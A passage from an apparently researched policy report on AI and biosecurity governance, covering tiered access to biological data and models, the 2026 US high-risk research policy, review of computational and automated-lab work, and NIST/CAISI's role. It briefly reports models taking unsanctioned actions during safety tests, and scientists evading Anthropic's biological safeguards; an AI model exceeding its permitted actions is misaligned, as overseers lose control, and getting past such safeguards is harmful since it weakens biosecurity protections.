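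They would apply the rules to all scientists, including those without government funding, which would avoid the main gap in the federal policy on DNA screening. If Congress is slow, the NIH could start with its own grantees. Most of the data in the upper levels comes from US laboratories, according to *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, a podcast with two members of the group, so a national rule could do a lot before other countries followed.

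The levels depend on Bloomfield and colleagues' assumption that functional data adds far more to a model's dangerous abilities than sequences alone do, because a virus's behaviour is hard to predict from its genome. That assumption could turn out to be wrong, and they acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences. If those models keep improving, restricting functional data will achieve less, and the obvious remedy, tighter controls on sequences, would affect far more scientists. Bloomfield and colleagues call their categories hypotheses and want researchers to test them by training comparable models with and without particular datasets.

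### Tiered access to the model

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for NTI, covers access to finished models. It assigns tools to four risk levels, which are separate from the data levels. The checks on a user depend on the tool's level and on whether the user receives the whole model or only sends requests to a copy hosted by the developer, through an application programming interface (API).

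| Risk level | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

The checks for an API are lighter because its host keeps control of the model and can notice an unusual number of requests, refuse worrying requests and close accounts. A developer can also release only part of a model, such as its code, which may be enough for reviewers to judge a new method. Releasing the training data as well would let anyone with enough skill and computing power rebuild the model.

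Some companies already make this distinction, partly for commercial reasons. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3 online but gives the weights only to users with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation. Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science used tiered access for security reasons when they shared material from the 2025 study of AI-redesigned proteins and DNA screening.

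A developer sets the risk level by comparing the tool with a list of misuse scenarios for its type, such as designing a more harmful toxin. The level can rise if the tool was trained or validated on new experimental data, can produce working designs unlike anything in nature, or makes predictions that hold across many organisms. Carter and Butchello would prefer a full assessment with biosecurity experts, but they recognise that many developers cannot get one.

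Their examples show how far apart the levels are. A model trained on protein sequences and structures to predict whether a protein will bind to another molecule belongs at level 1. Its developer can publish everything under an open-source licence without vetting users. Most of its training data would be BDL-0, but any viral protein structures the developer had newly determined would fall under BDL-1. Even a harmless model can therefore be trained on data that its developer should not simply post online.

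A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens, and validated with new experiments on how different variants behave, belongs at level 4. Suppose a virologist at a small public university wants to use it to compare vaccine candidates. For access through an API, the developer would:

- confirm her email address and her link to the university;
- speak to her by phone or video, or check a government identity document;
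- look for publications or other evidence that she works in science;
- check that she has completed training on misuse, if a suitable course exists.

To download the model, she would also have to document the project, perhaps with a grant award or the name of a colleague who knows her plans. Her licence would forbid her to pass the model on. She would need separate permission for the new experimental data, which would be BDL-3 or BDL-4 if it came from the kinds of virus those levels cover. She might well get access to the model through an API and never see the data. This would let her compare vaccine candidates, but not check how the developer built the model.

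The middle levels are less stable. Carter and Butchello assign level 2 to a broad model trained on diverse genomes but not validated in the laboratory. Evo 2 roughly fit this description when it was released. Researchers later used it to design working viruses that infect bacteria, which is a reason to consider a higher level, but the weights were already public. A developer who plans to release a model openly should therefore classify it by what users might plausibly demonstrate within a few years, although this will sometimes mean restricting a model that turns out to be harmless.

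Level 2 checks could be as simple as a registration form, but someone has to keep running them after the graduate student who built the tool leaves. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher doubts that academic laboratories will adopt managed access, since hosting a model costs money and earns them little credit. Carter and Butchello suggest that funders offer free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly, and that shared platforms take over the checks. These measures would solve much of the problem if someone funded them every year. The Frontier Model Forum warns that access limits may in any case become less effective as general-purpose AI improves.

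### The case for openness and the case for restriction

Biologists share data and models so that others can check their work and build on it. Most scientific journals and many funders require this sharing. A group at a US national laboratory kept an epidemic model closed for security reasons, and told Carter and Butchello that very few journals would then publish its results. Fewer people can also find mistakes in a closed model, which matters because public-health agencies may rely on it.

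Open models also protect small laboratories from losing access. Once scientists have downloaded a model, nobody can raise the price, withdraw the service or refuse them because their work seems unimportant. Managed access makes them depend on a gatekeeper, and gatekeepers in biology have a mixed record. NIH committees that decide who can see human genetic data can take months, and Bloomfield and colleagues report complaints that some decisions seemed arbitrary or meant to discourage particular lines of research. Scientists have little or no means of appeal.

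Poorer countries have more to lose from access controls. Several experts interviewed by Carter and Butchello pointed out that legitimacy checks tend to favour people at rich, established institutions. A new laboratory in West Africa may have no publication record or institutional email system, yet be the first to see an outbreak. Its staff may also hesitate to register with a platform that belongs to the US government. One interviewee mentioned scientists who feared that revealing their research interests could expose them to funding cuts or intimidation. A related dispute, over whether countries that contribute samples should share in the resulting vaccines, is a matter for international rules.

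Supporters of restriction point out that release is permanent. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) notes that nobody can recall high-risk data from the open web. A committee that wrongly restricts a dataset, however, can correct the mistake the following month, and the result is a delay. Even a small chance of contributing to a pandemic could justify many such delays.

Restricting access also supports the other safeguards. The Belfer Center warns that open-source models, which are outside companies' safety systems, can weaken the physical barriers to misuse. An August 2026 RAND report, described in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), recommends protecting biological tools and datasets even though some of them are contributing to medical advances.

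Closed tools can be easier to use than open ones. Running a large model takes expensive hardware and a programmer, and a poorly funded laboratory may have neither. A free API removes the need for both, so Carter and Butchello consider it a route to equitable access. This answers the objection about small laboratories only while the API stays free and its host treats applicants fairly, so the argument depends on public funding and a right of appeal.

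Restricting the most dangerous data, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose, would also help people who want open models. There would be less reason to worry about misuse of open-weight models, so developers could release more of them. This is attractive for computational biologists who never handle the restricted data, but the restrictions would burden the virologists who produce it.

### Whether a narrow slice avoids the conflict

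Both groups of data researchers argue that their controls would not affect most open science, because they would cover only a small share of biological data and only data that scientists have yet to create. That share is small for biology as a whole but much larger for virology. BDL-1 alone covers new sequences from every virus that infects animals, plants or fungi, so it would include routine work on crop and livestock diseases.

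The burden at BDL-1 might still be tolerable. GISAID, a widely used database of virus genomes, already requires users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms. Scientists who use it might notice little difference beyond closer logging and download limits. The change would be greater for databases that let anyone download everything anonymously, and for software that automatically combines data from many of them.

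Controls that cover only new data don't require withdrawing what is already public, which would be hopeless. But they have little effect at first and become more useful only as new data surpasses the old. Supporters cannot claim both that restricting pathogen data will bring its full security benefit and that scientists will keep almost everything they have now.

Outbreaks are the hardest case for data controls, because all the data on a new virus is new. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), the University of Virginia researcher suggests that the levels might have restricted much of the early research on the virus, including studies of how mutations affected its ability to enter cells and evade antibodies. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak.

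The exemption would have helped in 2020, but it depends on someone deciding that an outbreak is significant, and the most valuable weeks for sharing data may come before that decision. Vaccine designers may first need earlier research on related viruses, which would stay restricted unless the exemption covered it too. The exemption would also leave a permanent gap in security, because laboratories would publish functional data on a virus that had just been shown to spread among people, and nobody could restrict that data again when the outbreak ended. This is probably the right choice during a pandemic, when many people are already dying, but the controls would be weakest for some of the most relevant data.

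It may also be hard to restrict only a narrow slice of data. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing policy on dual-use research for making scientists judge what is "reasonably anticipated", a standard that people apply inconsistently, but their own draft levels use the same phrase. They expect the Pathogen Data Board to replace it with specific virus families, data types and quantities. Until then, a cautious university lawyer could classify far too much data as restricted.

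Managed access can also open data that is currently closed. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, a memo for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, Judd (2026) argues for it mainly as a way to promote innovation, because US biological data sits in separate collections that do not work together. A hospital or company that would never publish a dataset might let vetted researchers use it in a secure system. Managed access also suits the White House's Genesis Mission better than outright restriction does, because the mission aims to train AI on very large scientific datasets.

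Narrow controls therefore leave a smaller conflict, concentrated among virologists. The case for restriction is strongest at BDL-3 and BDL-4, where the data is most closely tied to human pandemics and relatively few people produce it. A government could begin there, with guaranteed deadlines and an automatic outbreak exemption. It could leave BDL-1 at simple registration until experiments show that restricting ordinary sequences makes a real difference to what models can do.

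### One verification system for models, data and DNA

The virologist in the example might have to prove who she is to a model's developer, the operator of a secure data system and a DNA supplier. Much of the work would be the same each time. Carter and Butchello based their checks partly on those that suppliers already make. Their level 2 check resembles what a supplier does for a harmless order, while the checks at levels 3 and 4 draw on how suppliers handle orders for sequences that resemble those of a pathogen or toxin. For those orders, suppliers often also ask an institution's biosafety officer to sign.

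*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues for checking a biological AI model's users rather than filtering its outputs, because predictions of what a sequence does are so unreliable. It borrows this approach from banking, where rules against money laundering require banks to know their customers. The approach depends on judging users' intentions, a problem that banks have not solved either.

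A common credential system would help small developers most, since they could accept credentials that someone else had checked. It could also help frontier AI companies. Some of the people who evaded Anthropic's biological safeguards were working scientists, and a recognised credential would give such people a legitimate way to ask for more access. The system would be a fully shared instrument if it served model developers, data holders and DNA suppliers.

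However, a single approval for everything would make the insider problem worse, because separate checks give several people a chance to notice something wrong. A mistaken refusal would also do more damage, since the scientist would lose access to models, data and DNA at once. A central record of who works on which pathogens would be valuable to spies and would alarm the scientists who already fear being identified.

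These problems mostly come from combining the check on a person's identity with the decision to give them access, which a government could keep separate. A shared credential could establish only that a person is who they claim to be and belongs to a particular institution. People without an institution could provide references from other scientists instead. Each organisation that holds a model or dataset, or receives a DNA order, would still decide whether the person's purpose justified access, and would keep its own records. The credential would expire after a fixed period, and its issuer would tell everyone who relied on it if it was stolen or if the person left the institution.

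Refusals are harder to share because a DNA supplier may refuse an order over a real threat, a missing document or an employee's excessive caution, and an automatic warning to every other provider would treat these alike. Providers should report serious suspicions to an authority that can investigate, and leave ordinary refusals to be resolved when the person next applies. This would make the shared system less powerful than one in which a single decision controlled all access, but scientists in poorer countries would have much less reason to fear it.

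## Reviewing laboratory research that uses AI

A scientist who has the model, the data and the DNA may still need permission to do the experiment. In the United States, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, changed the rules for giving that permission. The policy applies mainly to federally funded research. A team can design a dangerous organism on a computer without federal review, but it cannot use federal money to make one.

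### How the review works

Seven outcomes define dangerous gain-of-function research:

1. making a biological agent more harmful;
2. weakening people's immunity to it, or a vaccine's effect;
3. making it resist treatment or escape detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
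7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

Under the policy, research is dangerous if it is meant to produce, produces or has a substantial risk of producing one of these outcomes, and could also seriously harm society, for example by overwhelming hospitals or disrupting farm trade. Federal agencies may not fund such research anywhere in the world.

A second category, "potential" dangerous research, covers projects that experts would consider to have a "non-trivial likelihood" of leading to one of the outcomes. Agencies can fund these projects after an independent federal body has reviewed them to confirm that they fall outside the prohibited category. The investigator must change any experiment that would put a project in that category.

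The two categories are hard to tell apart. A law firm warns on Mondaq that institutions will need defensible procedures for distinguishing a substantial risk from mere potential. The policy gives no number for either, although a substantial risk leads to a ban and mere potential leads to a review.

Potential cases go from the investigator to a review committee at the institution, then to the funding agency and the federal body. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. The federal body's members must cover fields from microbiology to law enforcement. The required fields include cybersecurity but not AI or computational biology, though the body can add other fields.

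The review process depends on the investigator's first judgement, because a project that nobody flags never reaches the federal body. The funding agency checks each investigator's written statement, and the federal body may audit up to 25% of negative statements each year. A violation carries the same loss of funding as a breach of the DNA screening policy. Cautious universities may therefore flag a lot of harmless work, which would slow down the single body reviewing it.

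The seven outcomes closely resemble the categories that Pannu and colleagues used to decide which AI abilities to test. Evaluators and research reviewers could therefore share findings without first agreeing on a definition of danger. If a test showed that a new model was good at predicting which hosts a virus could infect, the federal body would know to look more closely at proposals that used that model.

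### Following a project across the boundary

The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even if it designs new forms of biological agents, unless the research involves an "entity of concern". Research does so if it takes place in a country that the government has listed, or if a listed institution or person carries it out outside the United States. The policy's review applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent that would meet either definition.

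Suppose a university team uses a biological AI model to propose altered versions of a virus, hoping to help vaccine designers prepare for them. The team then applies for a federal grant to build and test a few of the designs.

| Stage | Who reviews the project | When |
|---|---|---|
| The team creates designs on a computer | No federal reviewer, unless the team seeks federal money for this stage | Before any laboratory proposal |
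| It plans to build some of them | The investigator, then the institution's committee, which helps write an initial analysis of risks and benefits | Before the team submits the proposal |
| The agency considers funding the work | The agency, which asks the investigator and committee for a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks | Before federal review |
| The agency sends these documents to the federal body | The federal body, which makes a recommendation | Within 90 days where practicable |
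| The agency decides | The agency, which sets conditions on the grant | After the recommendation |
| The team builds and tests the designs | The investigator continuously, and the committee at least once a year | Until the project ends |

The 90 days start only when the federal body receives the documents, and the institution's committee has no deadline for its part. In an emergency, or for research critical to national security, senior officials can request a review within 30 days. The team must also buy its DNA from an approved supplier, which checks the sequence separately from the research reviewers.

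If the team also sought federal money for the design stage, the investigator would still have to state in writing whether the project was dangerous, since the government counts bioinformatics as life sciences research. The answer would normally be no, because the definition of dangerous research requires research "with a biological agent" and a sequence in a computer file is presumably not one.

Small changes to the project would affect who reviews it. A design partner in a listed country would make the computer work ineligible for federal money, even if nobody planned to handle a virus. If a private foundation paid for the laboratory work, the university would have to report the work to its main federal funder each year, but the federal body would not review it. If the team already had a grant for something else and decided to build the designs, it would have to stop, carry out the initial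 analysis and tell the agency.

The team could also post its designs online before applying for the laboratory grant. A later refusal would stop the team from using federal money to build them, but it would not stop anyone who had downloaded the designs from building them.

Under a new policy on high-risk life sciences research, the White House science office will convene an interagency group to monitor where biology and AI meet, including in silico research. The policy gives the group no power to review or stop a project and sets no date for it to report. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* therefore overstates the group's role by describing it as an oversight body that will review how people use AI.

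### What the 2024 policy did differently

The 2024 U.S. policy that this one replaced also left in silico (computer-based) research outside its binding rules. But it encouraged institutions to oversee such research, whoever funded it, if it could produce models "directly enabling the design" of an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a new agent. Its advice to researchers and institutions covered whether to do the work and how to share the results.

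The U.S. government's accompanying guidance was more practical. It suggested that developers of such models assess how someone might misuse them, consult their funder and choose between full, partial and no publication. It is unclear how many institutions followed this advice. They had little time to do so, because the 2024 policy took effect on 6 May 2025, according to COGR, an association of research universities, and President Trump ordered its replacement the same month. The new policy has no equivalent advice, so institutions that want to review computational work now have less official help.

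Laboratory research now faces stricter rules. Under the 2024 policy, a department could fund work that enhanced a pandemic pathogen if the benefits justified the risks and no safer method would answer the question as well. The new policy bans federal funding for dangerous research outright. It also moves reviews from separate departments to one federal body but keeps the 90-day review target.

The new policy also relies less on lists of named pathogens, an approach Pannu and colleagues recommend for testing AI models. As a result, investigators are less certain what the rules cover.

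### Implementation so far

The only agency notice found so far on carrying out the policy is NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 28 July. Under the notice, projects that NIH had already flagged as potentially dangerous remain paused until NIH sets its own requirements. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, traces the pause to an NIH notice of June 2025, so some researchers have waited more than a year.

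The federal body was due by 18 October 2026 and the lists of entities of concern by 17 November. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees. One passage of the policy also sets 17 November as the deadline for agency guidance, but another allows 180 days, which would mean January. NIH's notice uses the earlier deadline. No announcement of the body, no list of entities and no detailed guidance for institutions has been found. The government will lift the pause only when the guidance and the review system are both in place.

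The guidance will also have to specify which institutions need a committee. CITI Program notes that one part of the policy requires a committee only where researchers propose or support potentially dangerous work, while another requires one at every institution with federal life-science funding. On the broader reading, an institute that did only computational biology would need a committee even though it runs none of the experiments the committee would review.

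NIH is also rewriting its general biosafety rules, which date back to the guidelines written after Asilomar. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending them from genetic engineering to all biohazards and strengthening institutions' biosafety committees. In its summary of the changes, NIH (2026) limits the draft to biomedical research "in laboratory settings". If NIH adopts this wording, both sets of rules will cover laboratory work but not work done only on a computer.

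### Extending review to in silico research

The main argument for reviewing computational research is that laboratory review may come too late. A model or a set of designs can spread worldwide before anyone proposes an experiment, and the people who later build a design may not need a grant. Johns Hopkins has proposed extending federal oversight to computational research. In a *Nature* article that appears in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, Norman and Bailey say they want dual-use research policy to reflect the risks of AI while recognising the benefits of modifying viruses.

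The opposing argument is that a design is still far from being a threat. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace*, by engineers who work in vaccine manufacturing and public health security, notes that someone must still make the genetic material, assemble it and test it. Each step is a chance to intervene. Laboratory review also needs to cover only the few designs that a team wants to build, out of the thousands that a model may have generated.

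Reviewers would also struggle to judge designs from their sequences. Researchers had to build 285 of the AI-designed bacterial viruses to get the 16 that worked. In *Academics, it's so simple. Do no harm*, Wain-Hobson, a virologist and longstanding critic of gain-of-function research, takes this as evidence that nobody can easily deduce what a virus will do from its genome. He welcomes the new policy because he believes it stops scientists from turning AI designs into real pathogens, but it stops them only from using federal money to do so, and only when the result would meet the definition of dangerous research.

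The low success rate is a weaker argument if AI keeps improving. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, by a researcher in AI-based bioengineering, observes that the biggest change in a related task, designing proteins that bind to a target, has been the growing share of designs that work. The researcher thinks AI still cannot invent entirely new viruses, and that making a virus will continue to require access to the biological supply chain. Together, these points support keeping the main review at the laboratory while paying some attention to earlier steps.

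Universities have reason to fear the extra work. COGR complained that even the 2024 policy placed substantial new burdens on researchers, committees and administrators. A committee that had to approve every design would be overwhelmed, and most of its members would probably know little about AI.

A better approach would be to review the model once, before release. Crook proposes something similar in *Bio x AI*, a collection from the Federation of American Scientists. Developers would complete a checklist covering the model's size, training data, intended use, known dangers and safeguards, and a small multidisciplinary committee would examine it. He wanted to limit this review to models covered by the 2023 executive order on AI or by dual-use research policy. The order is no longer in force, but the government could instead limit review to the narrow class of models described in the 2024 advice.

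If funders required this review for that class, it could serve both AI and biological governance. The committee's findings could help set the level of access to the model, and the federal body could consult them when a team proposed to build one of the model's designs.

Without public review, AI companies make some of these decisions themselves by blocking requests. In Wain-Hobson's *Anthropic Park 2*, a professor worries that companies which consider research dangerous "can just shut it down". Wain-Hobson is more sympathetic to the companies, partly because the scientists in Anthropic's biological cases had tried to hide their identities. The professor still has a point, since a blocked scientist may have nobody independent to appeal to. If an institution's committee had approved the research, the scientist could show the company that approval, though the company should remain free to refuse.

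### Extending review to privately funded research

A modified virus is equally dangerous whoever funds the work, but the July policy only partly covers privately funded research. An institution that receives federal life-science funding must look for dangerous research in its privately funded projects and report what it finds. A company that receives none is only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight, though not doing so could affect its chances of getting federal funding later.

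The government acknowledges that stopping all dangerous research would require a new law. According to the policy, an interagency working group will explore ways to manage the risks, including those from private research.

The strongest objection to such a law is that the definition is too broad to impose on everyone. ASM, the US microbiologists' society, warns in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the policy's broad categories could impede the response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather invest in safe facilities and training than risk prohibiting useful research. ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, says in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that the policy is not meant to impede basic or applied research, but this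 does not help a company decide whether the definition covers its project.

A vague definition would do more damage in a law than in a funding condition. A university that misjudges a project may lose grants, but a law covering private companies without grants would need fines or criminal penalties. Companies would also have to show reviewers valuable trade secrets.

These are good reasons to write a narrower definition for private work, but not to exempt it. Congress could require any laboratory, public or private, to notify the federal body before starting work that clearly aims at one of the seven outcomes and could cause serious harm. Congress could add broader duties after the body had published enough decisions to show which work the rules covered.

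### Automated and remote laboratories

When the people who design an experiment never enter the laboratory, it is harder to say who should seek review. In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and robots carry them out. In a self-driving laboratory, an AI system also uses the results to choose the next experiment.

There may not be many of these laboratories yet. *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* rejects one high estimate in its title. But the business is growing. Ginkgo Bioworks has opened its autonomous laboratory in Boston to outside customers, who submit a protocol and receive a feasibility report and a price. The company plans to move all its research services there and remove its traditional benches.

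Three parties may each believe that another is checking an experiment. The AI developer may assume that the laboratory has safety staff. The laboratory may assume that a committee at the customer's university has approved the work. The customer may assume that a professional laboratory would refuse anything dangerous.

The July policy has no specific provisions for this arrangement. If the customer has a federal grant for the work, the investigator and institution are responsible for review. If the customer is a start-up without federal money, it has no duty to seek a review. The laboratory operator might have to review the work, because an institution that receives federal life-science funding must evaluate all the life-science research it conducts. On a plain reading, that includes experiments for private customers. An operator without federal funding has no such duty, and the policy gives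 the AI developer no role in the review.

Alexanian's proposal in the FAS collection would make cloud laboratory operators check both the customer and the experiment. She wrote it after the 2023 order on AI, when major cloud laboratories already did some screening but had no common standard. Operators already had people check automated protocols to avoid running experiments that would fail. These reviewers could look for dual-use problems at the same time, for instance while preparing a feasibility report like Ginkgo's.

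She also recommends sequencing the organisms customers send in, to confirm that the labels are correct. In a self-driving laboratory, the operator would check the engineered organisms again after a certain number of automated rounds. If the AI system ordered a sequence of concern, a person might have to approve the order.

Self-driving laboratories also make it harder to follow the policy's rule for unexpected results. An investigator whose funded work may have become dangerous must stop immediately and notify the institution and the agency within 24 hours. An AI system could run several rounds of experiments overnight and move well beyond the approved plan before anyone looked at the results. The institution's committee should set limits that software can enforce, such as which organisms the system may use, what changes it may make and how many rounds it may run. The robots would stop at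 any of these limits until a person approved further work.

The customer's institution would review the project and give the operator a record of its decision. The operator would refuse to start without that record and would check that the protocol matched it. The AI developer would make sure that the agent stopped at the agreed limits and kept a log that the institution and the operator could read. A start-up without a review committee would have to pay for an outside review, which could be expensive. The government could reduce the cost by approving a few independent committees to serve such customers and by exempting routine work with harmless organisms.

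## Choosing national institutions and laws

Somebody has to approve outside review committees, verify DNA screening services and check AI developers' test results. In the United States, several agencies share this work, mostly with little legal backing. According to the Congressional Research Service, no overarching federal law governs biosafety and biosecurity. The only enforceable legal penalties come from the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers a list of dangerous agents and toxins. Congress has not given any agency broad powers over AI either. Anyone designing a joint agenda therefore has to decide who should do the work and which laws should give them the authority to do it.

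### Four ways to organise the work

A single regulator would write the rules for AI developers, DNA suppliers and laboratories, inspect all three and punish violations. A lead agency would be an existing department that sets the direction while the others keep their own powers. A shared technical body would test models and screening software but leave decisions to the regulators that use its results. The government could also license private auditors and require companies to hire one.

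The ratings in the table are judgements, since no country has tried all four on this problem.

| Model | Expertise | Classified information | Independence | Cost to government | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single regulator | Must recruit specialists in both fields | Good, with cleared staff | Strong if a law protects its leaders | Highest | Slow to create, fast once it has powers |
| Lead agency | Usually strong in one field only | Depends on the department | Tied to the department's main mission | Moderate | Fast to set up, slow when agencies disagree |
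| Shared technical body | Best for testing | Good, with cleared staff | Depends on its right to publish | Moderate | Fast tests, but others must act on them |
| Licensed private auditors | Can pay market salaries | Hardest to arrange | Weak if companies choose and pay them | Lowest | Adds staff quickly once licensing exists |

A single regulator would need people who understand pathogens and people who understand AI models, and both are scarce. Creating it would also mean taking powers from agencies that already inspect laboratories. A bad appointment or a budget cut would weaken control in both fields.

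The Department of Commerce, which contains NIST, is the obvious American candidate for a lead agency. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI from Commerce to the Department of Energy, War or State. All three might handle secrets better than Commerce, whose main mission of economic growth could conflict with safety. Energy also has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. However, the health and agriculture departments run the Select Agent Program, so a lead agency chosen for its strength in AI would still depend on other departments for biology.

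Private auditors could add staff faster than a government can. Under a draft bill called the Great American AI Act, CAISI would license and oversee organisations that audit AI models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. DNA screening is moving in a similar direction, since NIST will verify private screening services. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) had urged the White House to go further and have private third parties assess suppliers' screening practices.

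The weakness of private auditing is that the auditor depends on its client. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) notes that AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. A licensing law could address this by having the government assign auditors and giving them a right to see the evidence. Secrecy would remain a problem, because an auditor of biological tests might need classified information, and each additional firm with clearance would increase the risk of a leak.

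### What NIST's two jobs have in common

NIST is the closest thing the United States has to a shared technical body for AI and biological risks. It tests frontier models through CAISI and must now also verify DNA screeners. CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reports that the new administration renamed it in June 2025 but kept its core tasks. The government renamed it again in autumn 2026, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term covers the same technologies.

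CAISI already does well on access to secrets. It gets access to models through voluntary agreements with developers, who often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, reports more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, gives feedback.

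NIST tests both AI models and DNA screeners to find weaknesses before someone else exploits them. Both teams need secret test material, cleared staff and a safe way to report what they find. They also need to know what the newest models can do with biological sequences.

NIST can give every screener the same set of test orders and count how many it handles correctly. Evaluating a frontier model is more open-ended, because nobody has a complete list of what the model might be able to do. Testing screeners needs mostly molecular biologists, while evaluating models needs mostly AI researchers. The results also differ in legal force. Suppliers to federally funded laboratories must use a verified screener, so a screener that fails loses those suppliers' business, but a developer that gets a worrying result from CAISI has no general legal duty to act on it.

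The strongest reason to keep the two jobs together is that one team may already have information the other needs. If CAISI finds that an unreleased model is unusually good at redesigning proteins, NIST's screening team could update its tests before the model comes out. This would partly make up for the fact that AI developers have no duty to warn screeners. However, NIST's announcement of the agreements does not describe any such exchange. Because the agreements are voluntary, a developer might share less if it thought its results would reach outside companies. The agreements should therefore specify what the screening team can learn and what it can pass on.

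Some of NIST's work already connects AI and biological risks. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's project on synthetic DNA also covers ways to reduce risks from AI design tools. NIST's AI Consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organisations, has a task group on chemical and biological security. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*, its members will share new approaches to measurement and evaluation. It is hard to tell how much this will achieve because NIST has not published records of the consortium's earlier meetings or accomplishments, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

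CAISI has also begun to set out how to measure uplift. On 24 November 2026 it opened NIST's draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment until 22 February. A common method would make it easier to compare results from different laboratories and companies. The studies of novices' uplift did not allow such comparisons.

### Money, influence and independence

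CAISI's budget is small even for one of NIST's two jobs. The Associated Press puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's. Transformer's figure for 2026 is about $15 million, which includes half of a two-year government loan, and it says the UK institute has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. Repeating the laboratory trial of novices twice a year, at its original cost, would use almost two fifths of CAISI's regular allocation. The Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million, but a narrower bill with a better chance of passing would provide at most $20 million.

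CAISI also has little influence over decisions. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and Transformer concludes that the tests had little effect on what happened. Instead, officials and business leaders with access to the president fought over the decision. Even excellent technical work can have no effect if no one has a duty to consider the findings.

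Extra legal powers may not be the only remedy. The UK institute has no direct regulatory powers either, but it works with other agencies, such as the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published accounts of recent models list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none that CAISI found. This evidence is imperfect because companies choose what to publish and CAISI may have reported its findings in secret.

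CAISI has had three heads since April 2026. The White House removed the first, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because he had worked at Anthropic, to which it was hostile. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reports that NIST's director then took over as acting head. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, though the centre still publishes general guidance. The UK institute has continued to publish unwelcome results, reporting in August that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unsanctioned actions during safety tests.

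In October the White House planned to move three senior CAISI officials into its offices, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to the national cyber director and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). According to the Associated Press, CAISI staff had been asked by November to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political officials will alter or suppress findings. Supporters think the move could bring CAISI more prominence and money.

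President Trump told OSTP to rewrite the government's biological research policy, and the office also leads the Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up American science with AI. After the move, the same office would write rules for biological research, promote AI in science and oversee people who test AI. This could make coordination much easier, but it would give a single set of political appointees control over all three. The move could also separate CAISI's leaders from the screening team at NIST, which would remove much of the benefit of having AI testing and screening in one institute.

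NIST has a milder version of the same conflict. In August 2026 it joined the Genesis Mission, and it will work with the Department of Energy on biotechnology, among other areas. An institute that promotes AI in biotechnology can still test it honestly, but its testers' budget should not depend on the success of those projects.

A shared technical body still looks like the best of the four models for a joint agenda, as long as regulators keep the power to decide. Congress could leave both jobs at NIST, with separate teams and budgets and a legal duty to exchange findings. It would need to protect CAISI's right to publish and require the responsible regulator to respond to serious findings within a fixed time. Licensed auditors could then take over routine checks. If Congress will not fund both teams, it would be better to fund the screening work first, because the policy for federally funded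 laboratories depends on NIST verification and would stall without it.

### One law or several

Recent American policy offers a limited test of whether to regulate AI and biology together. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed a wide-ranging executive order on AI that set rules for AI developers and called for a DNA screening framework, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released on 29 April 2024.

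The link to AI probably helped at this stage. Epstein and colleagues describe American screening policy as a series of reactive steps, and concern about AI prompted one of the largest. Without that concern, officials might have kept the voluntary guidance for several more years. In its *US framework for nucleic acid synthesis screening compliance*, the DNA supplier Eurofins Genomics still tells customers that the framework came from the AI order.

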